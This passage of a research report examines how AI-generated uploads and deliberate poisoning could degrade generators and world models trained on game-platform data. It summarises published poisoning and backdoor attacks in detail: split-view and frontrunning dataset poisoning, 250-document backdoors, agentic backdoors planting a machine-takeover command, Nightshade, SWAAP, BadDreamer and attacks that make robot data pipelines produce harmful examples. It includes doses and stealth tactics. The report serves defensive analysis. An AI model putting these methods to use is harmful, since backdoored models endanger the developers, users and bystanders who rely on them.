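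### Which assumption fits an open platform?

*Position* argues that deleting all earlier data after each generation is unrealistic. An open platform is closer to accumulation, because old uploads stay as new ones arrive. Unlike in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' set-up, people also keep uploading their own work, which helps. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) observes that there has been comparatively little theoretical work on this case, in which new real and synthetic data arrive together.

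The outcome may depend on how fast human-made and AI-made uploads each grow. Suppose a training set starts with 1.5 million human-made objects and gains another 300,000 every year. It also gains 300,000 AI-made objects in the first year, and that number triples annually. Even with nothing deleted, the human-made share falls to 86% after one year, 64% after two and 38% after three.

A platform would move closer to replacement if it fine-tuned a model only on recent uploads or removed work that creators stop sharing. Removal will shrink the human-made part of the training data if experienced builders withdraw their work more often than Build's users do. However, AI-made uploads on Roblox come from several companies' models, so an error peculiar to one model makes up a smaller part of the next training set than it would in a laboratory loop. This mix of models would not reduce flaws that they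 all share.

### Images, video and 3D objects

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports a further symptom in diffusion models, which generate a picture by gradually removing noise. When these models train repeatedly on generated images, they increasingly copy their training images, because each round of generated images is less varied than the last. Choosing more varied images for each round improved both quality and diversity. On a platform, the same tendency could worsen the problem of near copies, such as the dragon head that one creator got from Cube.

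For video, the evidence comes from single rounds of training, so it doesn't show what happens over successive generations of models. *DynaVid* (2026) found that a model trained on computer-rendered video produced video with the same artificial look. The developers instead used only the motion from the rendered clips, but they also had to include motion from real video, because a model fine-tuned on synthetic motion alone overfitted to its patterns. *Exploring the Role of Synthetic Data Augmentation in Controllable Human-Centric Video Generation* (2026) found that adding simulated clips of people improved a video generator on several measures, probably by supplying rare poses and lighting, but that increasing their share involved a trade-off.

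Some developers deliberately train world models on generated video. *Yume-1.5* (2025) describes an interactive world model whose developers worried that training only on real footage of one kind would make it lose the general abilities of the video generator it started from. They used another generator, Wan 2.1, to make 80,000 videos from varied captions, scored them automatically and kept the best 50,000. The *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar screening of generated videos for training robots. Unlike developers who collect uploads, Yume-1.5's developers knew where every clip came from and how much generated material they were adding.

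3D generators may decline over repeated rounds of training on AI-generated data, but this is an inference from work on text and images. Sampling error should affect them in the same way, and rare objects already have few examples.

### Selection by users and verifiers

People don't publish everything a generator gives them. They may ask for four castles and keep one, and that choice changes what the next model learns. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, build on a 2024 result by Ferbach and colleagues, who showed that when a model trains repeatedly on the outputs users pick, it converges on whatever they like most. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the share of output x in the next generation is

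pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × w(x) / w̄ₜ,

where w(x) measures the appeal of x and w̄ₜ is the average appeal of the current model's output.

Suppose a model makes equal numbers of grey and pink castles, and users find grey ones twice as appealing. As successive models train on users' uploads, the grey share rises from 50% to 67%, then 80%, 89% and 94%, even without sampling error. On average, users get more of what they prefer, but those who want pink castles get fewer of them.

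Wei and Zhang added malicious users, whom a rival company might recruit to pick outputs that ordinary users dislike. If malicious users in the castle example favour pink by two to one, Wei and Zhang's formula implies that grey still takes over completely as long as they make up less than a third of all users. At 40%, the grey share settles at 80%, and at 50% it never rises above half. More generally, Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps moving towards genuine preferences if the malicious choices correlate positively with those preferences. This guarantee no longer holds if the correlation is negative, even when real data is mixed in.

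An automatic verifier could replace or supplement users' choices. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* cites work from 2025 in which sufficiently effective verification of synthetic data reduced collapse. For a generated door, software could check that the mesh is watertight and that the script opens the door. But a verifier that tests each door separately would pass a thousand working doors with the same design, so the software would also need to check for variety across the doors.

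### Can a developer tell which uploads are AI-made?

A platform can record the origin of objects made with its own tools at the moment of creation. This is the most dependable kind of label, but it doesn't cover objects generated elsewhere and then uploaded. For those, the platform depends on the uploader to disclose the use of AI, which the uploader may prefer not to do. Olson cites a 2025 study from New York University in which disclosing AI's involvement in an advertisement cut clicks by 31.5%. Players may react differently, but creators could reasonably fear the same effect.

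Labels would also be more useful on individual objects and scripts than on whole games. AI is involved in more than 80% of the top games, so a yes-or-no label on each game would exclude most of the popular ones from a "human-made" dataset, including all the parts that people built by hand. Labels on objects would still have to account for those that are only partly AI-generated, such as a hand-built door with a handle made by Cube.

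A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into its output so that software can recognise it later. The pattern is part of the file, so detecting it doesn't depend on the uploader's honesty. But watermarks only identify output from generators whose developers added them, and routine edits, such as simplifying a mesh, changing its texture or joining it to other parts, can damage them.

Detectors look for signs of AI in the content itself, whereas *ForTIFAI* (2025) avoids having to classify each text as human or AI-made. A language model assigns a high probability to text it has written, so the method reduces the influence of tokens that the model already predicts confidently during training. With this change, the model could tolerate more than 2.3 times as large a share of synthetic data without getting worse. The method may work less well on the output of other models, however,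 because it relies on a model's confidence in its own writing. The result for text also doesn't establish that the method would work on meshes.

When most uploads are AI-made, even a fairly accurate detector leaves many AI-made objects in the training data. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-made objects and wrongly flags 5% of human-made ones. These rates are hypothetical, and a developer would have to measure the real ones on its own uploads.

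| AI-made share of 100,000 uploads | AI-made objects that remain | Human-made objects that remain | AI-made share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 76,000 | 2.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 47,500 | 9.5% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 19,000 | 29.6% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row almost a third of the filtered set is still AI-made. The detector's accuracy would probably also fall as generators improve.

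A developer can avoid some of this by keeping an archive of objects uploaded before good generators were widely available, since the early date is fairly strong evidence that a person made them. *Context Collapse* recommends keeping such an archive and adding generated data to it. The archive would need replacements for whatever creators withdraw, and it would contain no human-made examples of anything that became popular later.

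## How could an attacker get harmful data into training, and how much is needed?

A faulty door can get into a training set by accident, but someone who wants to change a model's behavior has to plan for four conditions. The developer must collect data from a source the attacker can alter. The altered data must pass the developer's filters, and enough of it must remain to influence the model. The attacker must also gain something from the result, which may appear months later and on other people's screens.

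An attacker loses uploads at both collection and filtering, and these losses multiply. Suppose a developer collects half of all eligible uploads, and its filters keep 60% of those from the attacker. If the attacker submits 100 eligible uploads, about 30 would reach the model. If those 30 are copies of one object, removing duplicates might leave only one.

### Players, groups, suppliers and insiders

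The table compares four kinds of attacker. Its entries follow from how platforms collect data rather than from known cases.

| Attacker | Access | Filters | Influence | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player | their own uploads, ratings and recordings | must pass all of them without knowing the rules | a few items | a joke, or an advantage in a game |
| A group with many accounts | hundreds or thousands of items | can see which uploads moderators remove, but not which ones the training filters drop | possibly enough for a rare kind of object | promotion, protest, or damage to a rival |
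| A dataset supplier | a whole collection, including its labels | may face lighter checks because the developer trusts the source | a large share of the data | payment for fake data, or influence over the buyer's model |
| An insider | the training set, the filters or the model itself | can exempt data from them | as much as the attacker wants | sabotage, or a bribe |

A group of attackers is most exposed when its accounts resemble one another in age, timing or content. A malicious supplier would have fewer items to disguise, but its contract identifies it. Roblox also takes data from suppliers and contractors, so an attack could come from people who don't play on its platform. A developer who starts from someone else's open-source model, as Roblox did for the video model in Roblox Reality, also depends on whoever trained that model.

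### Changing a source before or after collection

Large web datasets often consist of links and captions, so each user has to download the pictures. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit the time between listing and download. If the owner of a web address stops paying for it and it lapses, an attacker can buy it and put a different picture behind the old link, which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and the downloader see different content.

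An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.02% to 0.79% across the ten datasets in the study. COYO-700M was already exposed on the day it was released, because collecting its images had taken nearly a year. By then, web addresses hosting 0.1% of them were for sale at under $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the lapsed addresses, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they intended in 60% of cases. Attacks meant to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe worked more than 90% of the time.

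The other route, which the team calls frontrunning, relies on timing. Wikipedia's editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies rather than on the live site. The copying followed a public schedule and a predictable order, so an attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied. The edit would stay in the copy even if an editor soon removed it from the site. The team estimated that an attacker could have got edits into 6.5% of English articles, not counting obstacles such as blocked accounts. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Unlike the $60 route, this one requires no purchase, because anyone can edit Wikipedia for free.

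These were demonstrations and estimates, and the team edited no articles. It also searched two of the link datasets for signs that anyone had already bought addresses to poison them, and found none.

Lapsed addresses are a risk for datasets that link to files on small websites, such as a hobbyist's page of 3D models. A link to a gameplay video on a large video site is a harder target because the site's address is unlikely to lapse. An attacker would need control of the uploader's account and a way to put new footage behind the same link. An asset store holds the files itself, so there is no lapsed address for an attacker to buy. But if creators can update their items, a developer may later collect a different version from the one moderators checked.

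Timed changes could work against maps and stores that developers copy at a known moment. The 212-storey tower in Melbourne shows the effect, although no attacker was involved. The game kept the error after a volunteer had corrected the map. Roblox's advance notice that training would start on 10 September 2024 gave creators time to withdraw items, but an attacker could also have used it to time an upload. An item that moderators removed from the store in October could stay in a training copy made in September unless the company deleted it there too.

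### Malicious files already in asset stores

Attackers can clearly get a harmful file into an asset store. Roblox's *Vulnerabilities from third-party assets* warns developers that 3D models from the Creator Store can contain scripts that give their creators control of a game's server. Roblox also calls these scripts backdoors, but it means a way into a running game, not something a trained model has learned. The building or vehicle that carries the script may look and work normally until, for instance, a certain player joins.

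In *Malicious scripts inside cafe models*, a post on Roblox's developer forum, a creator describes finding the same disguised script in several free café models. The script loaded more code from an item its author controlled, so the author could change what the script did after someone had inspected it. Another forum post, *Dangerous Models, or why does the toolbox even exist?*, describes an older pattern. Its writer says that the first such scripts only copied themselves from model to model, that later ones deleted saved data and disrupted games, and that bots eventually filled the library with infected copies.

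An honest creator can also spread a malicious file. AV-Comparatives' *Malware in the Marketplace* describes infected files on Fab, a marketplace for 3D assets. When someone opened one in the modelling program Maya, hidden code installed itself on their computer and copied itself into every scene they worked on. Anything they later uploaded could carry the infection, even if their account had a good reputation.

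All of this code targets games or creators' computers, and none of the accounts mentions an attempt to influence a trained model. The accounts are good evidence that attackers can place many harmful files in stores, but they don't show that those files would change a model trained on them. A generator that learns only shapes, like Cube, ignores scripts. A coding assistant might learn a malicious line and repeat it in other people's games. Roblox's filters for malicious code and rare tokens should make that less likely, though the rare-token filter may miss a script that bots have copied into hundreds of store models.

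### Why the number can matter more than the share

If 250 of the 1.5 million objects in Cube's training set were poisoned, they would make up 0.017% of it. Experiments with language models suggest that a model is not much safer just because the poisoned share is small.

In the largest of these studies, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

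Earlier researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the data would be about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

The result probably occurs because the trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents. The model learns nothing from clean documents about what should follow the phrase, so adding more of them does not weaken the poison's effect. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of documents, and Souly and colleagues suspect that the attack needs a certain number of adjustments from poisoned batches to work. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

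The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When it varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked. Fine-tuning could also give an attacker a way in, because companies often buy the examples from contractors.

The 250-document finding has limits. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and the study did not test whether its backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. Anthropic's summary stresses that gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour. It also argues that writing 250 documents is easy and that the attacker's main problem is getting them into the training set. At the loss rate in the earlier example, an attacker would need about 830 uploads to get 250 through, which is a lot for one player but not for a group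 with bots.

In a harder follow-up a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset and trained models on it from scratch. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. They designed the poisoned data to make the agents run a command that would give the attacker control of the machine.

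The backdoor survived. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might contain, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest (600 million). When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

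The amount of poison made a large difference here. In one series of runs with the rare string, Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005%, and the attack's success rate fell from 20% of prompts to 1.4%. The smaller share still meant 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that the gibberish attack needed, so 250 is not a universal threshold. The low success rates are noisy, since a run at 0.01% succeeded on 0.8% of prompts, fewer than the run with less poison. Every run used the same amount of text, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

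For general damage to a model, the poisoned share of the training data is still the natural measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises as that share grows, and finds that the increase also depends on the model's size and how long it has trained. More clean text should help in this case, because the model learns from it the same skill that the poison harms.

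### Clean data that strengthens poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which adding clean data made poison take effect rather than weakening it. In one, a language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. The lists contained no German, and every request came from a user called Michael. A copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. After training on the mixture, the copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none of the others.

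This experiment relies on language models' odd ability to pass a trait to copies of themselves through seemingly unrelated output, but another of the team's experiments does not. The researchers took 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4, put a white patch in the corner of each and labelled them all 7. They fine-tuned a small image classifier on these together with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the classifier classified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 normal, correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. Adding 9,000 extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it from 9.8% to 6.2%.

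In the report's earlier example of doors and red signs, the attacker's recordings show characters walking through closed wooden doors with a red sign beside them. By themselves, these recordings suggest that characters can walk through wooden doors. Ordinary recordings show that wooden doors are solid, so the sign is the only explanation left. The model may then also predict that a character can walk through an iron door with a red sign, although no recording showed such a door.

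Clarke and colleagues capture the idea in a formula. The fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is present is

L = 1 / (1 + b/P + b/(a + qC)),

where P is the number of poisoned examples, C is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and b stand for how strongly training resists blaming the behaviour on the task and on the trigger. The trigger is a small detail, so b is much larger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and b = 1,500, the formula gives:

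| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Resemblance (q) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | none | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 1 | 14% |

The experimental results broadly match the formula. When the team replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared, and the backdoor needed about 500 poisoned examples regardless of how much clean data there was. The formula does not explain why another model, Gemma-3-4b, learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

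On a busy platform, ordinary users would supply the contrasting examples, so the attacker wouldn't have to. A developer could test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with the rest of the training data. So far the evidence covers fine-tuning of two small language models and one tiny image classifier, all on data that the researchers built for the purpose.

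### Nightshade and the meaning of a word

An attacker doesn't need a trigger to change what a generator draws for an ordinary word. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) observe in *Nightshade* that even a huge dataset contains few pictures of any one thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, the word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of captions, so an attacker targeting that word has to outweigh only the pictures related to it.

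The Nightshade team first tried plain mislabelling, such as cat pictures with captions about dogs. It trained an image generator from scratch on a million pictures, with an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each target word. When the team added 500 mislabelled pictures, people judged the attack successful 82% of the time, and with 1,000 they did so 98% of the time. But a filter that compares pictures with captions would catch most of these. Nightshade's pictures look like dogs to a person and match their captions, but small changes to the pixels make a neural network process them as cats. Adding 50 of these pictures gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and adding 200 gave more than 84%.

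The number of poisoned samples needed rose in proportion to the amount of related clean data, and averaged about 2% of it. This differs from the gibberish attack because clean pictures of dogs counteract the false association between "dog" and cats, whereas clean documents never use the gibberish attack's phrase and so can't counteract what the model learns about it.

Poisoning "fantasy art" also damaged pictures of dragons, and 250 separate attacks on one model left it unable to generate meaningful images. Shan and colleagues proposed the method to help artists deter companies from scraping their work without permission, so an attacker may simply want developers to leave the work alone. 3D artists could have the same motive.

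Having few examples of each kind of object is even more of a problem in 3D. About 47,000 Objaverse objects had a confirmed category, and they covered more than a thousand categories, so each category had fewer than 50 objects on average. Two per cent of 50 is one object. This applies the rule well beyond the conditions in which Shan and colleagues measured it, but it suggests that rare objects need the most careful checking.

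The method would not transfer directly to a generator like Cube, which learns shapes without colour and gets its captions from another model. An attacker would have to mislead or tamper with that captioning model. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes earlier work in which poisoning an image-captioning model corrupted the training data of image generators that relied on its captions.

### Image, video and 3D generators

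Backdoors in image generators have mostly needed far more than 250 poisoned items. In *TooBad* (2026), a backdoor in a diffusion model begins to appear when 0.2% of the training images are poisoned, and works 93% of the time at 1%. Two older methods in the same comparison fail completely below 5%. In a dataset the size of Cube's, 0.2% would be 3,000 objects and 1% would be 15,000. A supplier could deliver that many, and a group using bots might, but a single player could not.

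Some of these attacks are impossible for someone who can only upload content. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) criticises existing backdoor attacks on generators for assuming some control over training, because the attacker has to change what the model optimises or decide which inputs belong with which outputs. In *BadVideo* (2025), for example, an attack on text-to-video generators, the attacker adds a trigger to some prompts, hides chosen content in the matching videos, and fine-tunes the generator on them before other people use it. An insider or someone who distributes a ready-made model could do this, but a player who posts a gameplay video does not control the fine-tuning and often does not control the caption.

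*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an attack that requires changing only the training data and gives the attacker an obvious way to profit. The poisoned pictures contain a company's logo as a natural part of the scene. A generator trained on them adds the logo to new pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In a virtual world, the equivalent would be a drinks brand that keeps appearing on generated shopfronts. The experiments used collections of images that people share for fine-tuning, where each picture has more influence than it would in a large training set.

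Published attacks on 3D systems target single scenes. *StealthAttack* (2025) poisons 3D Gaussian splatting, a method that reconstructs one place from photographs of it, to plant an illusion in the reconstruction. Each scene has its own small set of photographs, so one contributor can supply much of the set, for example at a landmark that few Pokémon Go players have filmed. A text-to-3D generator, by contrast, learns from hundreds of thousands of objects made by many people. No published experiment appears to have poisoned such a generator, so any estimate of how many bad objects an attacker would need is a guess based on experiments with text and image models.

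An attacker might not need to upload anything. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single poisoned video generator or world model can produce many poisoned examples, which contaminate other models trained on them. If creators used such a generator to make doors for their games, they would publish the poisoned doors themselves, from established accounts and without meaning any harm.

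## What have poisoning experiments on world models shown?

Poisoning a world model can harm an agent that nobody has tampered with, because the agent relies on the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues list several things an attacker could corrupt in such a model, including its predictions of how the world changes after an action, how dangerous a situation is and what an agent can do with an object.

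In 2026, researchers demonstrated several poisoning attacks on world models in the laboratory. They made simulated robots fail at their tasks, a driving model miss a delivery rider and a video world stop responding to its controls. None of the experiments tested uploads from a gaming platform. The attackers' access ranged from adding clips to a dataset to running the whole training process, which affects how much each experiment shows about the danger from ordinary users.

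### SWAAP: small errors that change a plan

Suppose a character can jump 3 metres and comes to a gap 3.1 metres wide. A world model that overestimates jumps by 20 centimetres is almost right, but a planner that relies on it will make the character jump and fall. The same error in predicting a walk across open ground would make no difference. An attacker who wants to do a lot of damage with small changes has to find the errors that alter a plan.

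*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) automates this search with an attack called SWAAP. In its scenario, a developer has trained a world model on a million clean transitions and fine-tunes it on 5,000 new ones, collected from robots or simulations in use. The attacker can alter the recorded next state in up to 500 of the new transitions, but not the starting state, action or reward. In the main tests, the attacker can also inspect the model's weights and compute with them (white-box access), and can collect clean transitions from a copy of the environment.

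SWAAP first looks for a false world model M that minimises

J(P, π*(M)) + λ L(M, P),

where π*(M) is the policy π that maximises J(M, π).

P is the real environment. J is the return, the total reward that a policy collects in a given world, with later rewards counting slightly less. π*(M) is the best policy under the false model M, so the first term is the return of that policy in the real environment, which the attacker wants to be low. L is the average squared difference between M's predictions and what really happens, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to keeping L small. In the gap example, the best plan under M is to jump, which collects no reward in reality, while L stays small because M is wrong only about jumps.

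This problem is hard to solve because a change to M affects the real return only through the plans that M leads to. The software therefore alternates between letting a policy adapt to the current M and adjusting M to make the policy do worse in the real environment. It weights each transition by its immediate reward plus the value of the next state to work out which predictions matter to the policy.

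The attacker still has to get M into the victim's model using nothing but altered data. In its second stage, SWAAP chooses the altered next states to minimise

(1 − α)(1 − cos(g, g*)) + α Σᵢ (‖s̃ᵢ − s′ᵢ‖ − ‖M₀(sᵢ, aᵢ) − s′ᵢ‖)².

g is the gradient that the poisoned data produces in training, and g* is the gradient that would move the model's weights towards M. The first part is zero when the two gradients point the same way, because their cosine is then 1. In the second part, s′ᵢ is the true next state, s̃ᵢ is the altered one, and M₀ is the victim's model before fine-tuning. This part is zero when each alteration is as large as the model's own error on that transition. If the model misjudges a landing point by 5 centimetres, the attacker moves the recorded landing point by about 5 centimetres, in whichever direction most helps the attack. The weight α was at least 0.9 in the main tests, so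 the attack prioritised concealment.

SWAAP makes its 500 alterations to the transitions that are least consistent with M. The whole calculation took one to just over two hours on a workstation with one consumer graphics card.

### What SWAAP did to the agents

The main victim was TD-MPC2, an agent that compares 512 possible sequences of three actions before each move. Hu and colleagues tested it on 12 simulated tasks, ten times each. The table gives the average return for six of those tasks. For the "random target" column, the team replaced M with randomly distorted predictions and left the second stage unchanged. The last column shows the results when the team installed M directly, which an attacker who controls only data could not do.

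| Task | Clean data | Random target | SWAAP | M installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog-run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| humanoid-run | 584 | 567 | 515 | 189 |
| cheetah-run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| soccer | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |
| push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| stack-cube | 170 | 137 | 141 | 106 |

SWAAP reduced the agent's return by 25% on dog-run, in which a simulated dog has to run, but by only 4% on cheetah-run. Random targets did more damage than SWAAP on push and slightly more on stack-cube, though the stack-cube difference is well within the variation between runs. The search for a harmful M therefore did not always help at these cautious settings. With less weight on concealment, SWAAP generally did more damage than random targets.

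A model's average prediction error was a poor guide to how much poisoning harmed the agent's performance. On dog-run, poisoning raised the error only from 5.2% to 6.4% of the size of the state, yet the agent's return fell by a quarter. On push, the error more than doubled, from 8.0% to 17.1%, and the return fell by 8%.

Planning further ahead made the agent more vulnerable in one test. On humanoid-walk, the attack reduced the agent's score from 855 to 594 when it planned three steps ahead, and from 687 to 49 when it planned six. This is probably because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state, so errors build up along the plan.

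The same task gives some evidence on whether the number of poisoned records matters more than their share. With 500 altered transitions out of 5,000, the average return was 521, compared with 866 on clean data. Adding clean transitions to reach a total of 25,000 only partly restored the return, to 679. In a separate test with 250 altered transitions out of 5,000, the return was 739. So 500 altered transitions making up 2% of the data did more harm than 250 making up 5%. This fits the finding from language models that the number can matter more than the share, but the scores varied so much between episodes that the comparison is only suggestive.

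### Could SWAAP work on recordings?

SWAAP alters the model's compressed internal version of the next state, so someone who uploads a video would have to find a picture that the model compresses into the altered state. Hu and colleagues made one preliminary attempt to work from raw observations. The attacker did not have the victim's weights and used a different model, trained only on soccer. The victim's return fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on soccer and from 1,290 to 1,064 on push. The spread between episodes was larger than either drop, so this is weak evidence that the attack works without white-box access.

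Continuous recordings create another difficulty because the state that ends one transition also starts the next, so changing only one copy leaves a mismatch. The team tried a version that changes both copies. Altering 5% of the transitions this way lowered the return on humanoid-walk from 868 to 784.

The attack also had some effect on a second, image-based world model, DINO-WM. With 15% of the samples poisoned, the agent's success at pushing a T-shaped block into place fell from 92% to 77%. The team tried only to make the agent do badly, not to make it do anything in particular, and left larger models for later work. A simple detector missed most of the poisoned sequences at the main settings.

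### BadDreamer: a rider who disappears

An attacker can also plant a false prediction without calculating anything from the model's weights. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) did this to VaViM, an open world model for self-driving cars. VaViM takes four frames from a car's front camera and predicts the next four. A separate action module, VaVAM, plans the car's path from VaViM's internal representation of that future.

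The researchers took real driving sequences of eight frames and inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four. They used manual editing and AI image tools to match the rider's size, position and lighting to the scene. They left the last four frames unchanged, without the rider. Each poisoned sequence therefore teaches the model that a rider like this is about to vanish.

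In this scenario, the attacker can add sequences to the fine-tuning data but cannot change the driving routes that the action module learns from. The developer fine-tunes the world model in the usual way. In every poisoned example, the future that the model is trained to predict is real footage, so it learns to produce an ordinary, realistic street instead of a glitch that someone might notice.

At the higher of two doses, poisoned sequences made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, or about 1,700 sequences in each pass through it. The team edited 1,500 frames to make them. In the strict test, the rider was visible in all four frames before the prediction began.

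| Fine-tuning data | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Unsafe planned path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The first row shows that even a model trained on clean data sometimes lost the rider. Poisoning at 5% raised that rate by about 74 percentage points. It also affected the planned path, although the action module had learned only from correct routes. When the team included cases in which the rider was visible in only some of the frames, the share with both failures fell from 86.2% to 64.8%.

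On ordinary footage, the poisoned model performed better than the model trained on clean data, so a developer comparing the two would have preferred it. Its pictures were closer to real footage, with a Fréchet distance of 22.8 compared with 29.5, and its planned paths had a lower error, at 33.8 compared with 37.2.

Shuai and colleagues also tested objects similar to the trigger. A rider in blue vanished in 34.2% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. The team takes this as a sign that the backdoor depends on its particular trigger, but both rates are about twice the 18.8% at which the yellow rider vanished with the clean model. The backdoor therefore probably responds to some similar objects too, in which case an ordinary road user could trigger it by accident.

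The experiment tested one driving system with one trigger. The team counted a path as unsafe if it continued forward when the car should have given way. The team never let the car drive, so the results do not include collisions.

The same method could in principle work on gameplay video. A player could edit a particular monster into the first half of a clip and leave the second half unchanged. A model trained on many such clips might predict that the monster will soon disappear and is therefore harmless.

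### Safe recordings that lead to dangerous examples

Developers increasingly use world models to produce training data. They give the model the opening frames of a real recording and have it generate new examples, which costs less than making more recordings. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on this step. The attacker leaves the world model's weights unchanged and supplies recordings of a robot behaving safely, with small pixel changes that cause the model to generate harmful examples.

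This attacker can alter only video frames, while the developer still chooses the instructions and rewards. But the attacker needs white-box access to the world model to compute the changes. Rathbun and colleagues consider such access plausible because large world models are so expensive to train that many developers are likely to use the same public ones.

The team's first attack targets models that generate a video from opening frames and a written request. The researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 on simulated robot tasks. In one scene, a toy train and a bomb are on a table, and the developer asks for a video of a robot arm putting the train into a gift box. The attacker adjusts the opening frames until the model processes the request for the train much as it would a request for the bomb.

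The researchers tried this with nine dangerous objects and judged the resulting videos by eye. The table shows three of the objects and the average across all nine. A vague request might mention "the toy train", and a specific one "the blue and red toy train".

| Camera position | Request | Gun in gift box | Cereal box on stove | Knife in microwave | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different from training | vague | 100% | 90% | 20% | 42% |
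| Slightly different from training | specific | 95% | 65% | 5% | 26% |
| Same as in training | vague | 50% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Same as in training | specific | 10% | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Without an attack, the average was about 1% from either camera position. Each percentage for a single object comes from 20 videos, so one video changes it by five points. Even so, it is fairly clear that the attack worked best when the model was given an unfamiliar view or an imprecise request. A developer can write more specific requests, but an attacker who supplies the recordings can choose the camera angle and the objects. User-built worlds contain many unusual objects and views, so a model that starts from them might be easier to attack.

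The successful videos were often strange. For example, a cheese grater would turn into a steak just before the arm picked it up. The team counted this as a success because the arm's movements would have picked up the grater in the real scene. Many of the failed attacks also spoiled the video, so they would have produced useless training data even without the dangerous act.

Rathbun and colleagues did not train a robot on these videos, in which objects appeared from nowhere or the arm grasped them in impossible ways. The inverse dynamics model meant to infer the robot's actions also did not work well enough in the new scenes. The first attack therefore shows that altered frames can change what a world model generates, but not that a robot would learn the dangerous behaviour.

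### Punishing every action except one

The team's other attack targets models that predict the result of an action. The researchers tested it on DINO-WM in a simple simulation where an agent has to get past a wall to reach a goal. They also tested how the attack affected an agent trained entirely on the model's predictions.

The attacker chose one action, a move down and to the right, and altered 5% of the starting pictures, which also contained a trigger object. When the agent started from one of these pictures, the model's predictions stayed normal if it took the attacker's action but collapsed into useless images if it took a very different one. The agent earned rewards for getting closer to its goal, which was impossible once the predictions had collapsed, so it learned to take the attacker's action whenever the trigger was present.

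The researchers trained agents with and without poisoning, five times each, and tested them in the real simulation. When the trigger was in view, the poisoned agents chose the attacker's action much more often than the clean agents did. One poisoned agent repeatedly ran into the bottom right corner and failed. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed as well as the clean ones.

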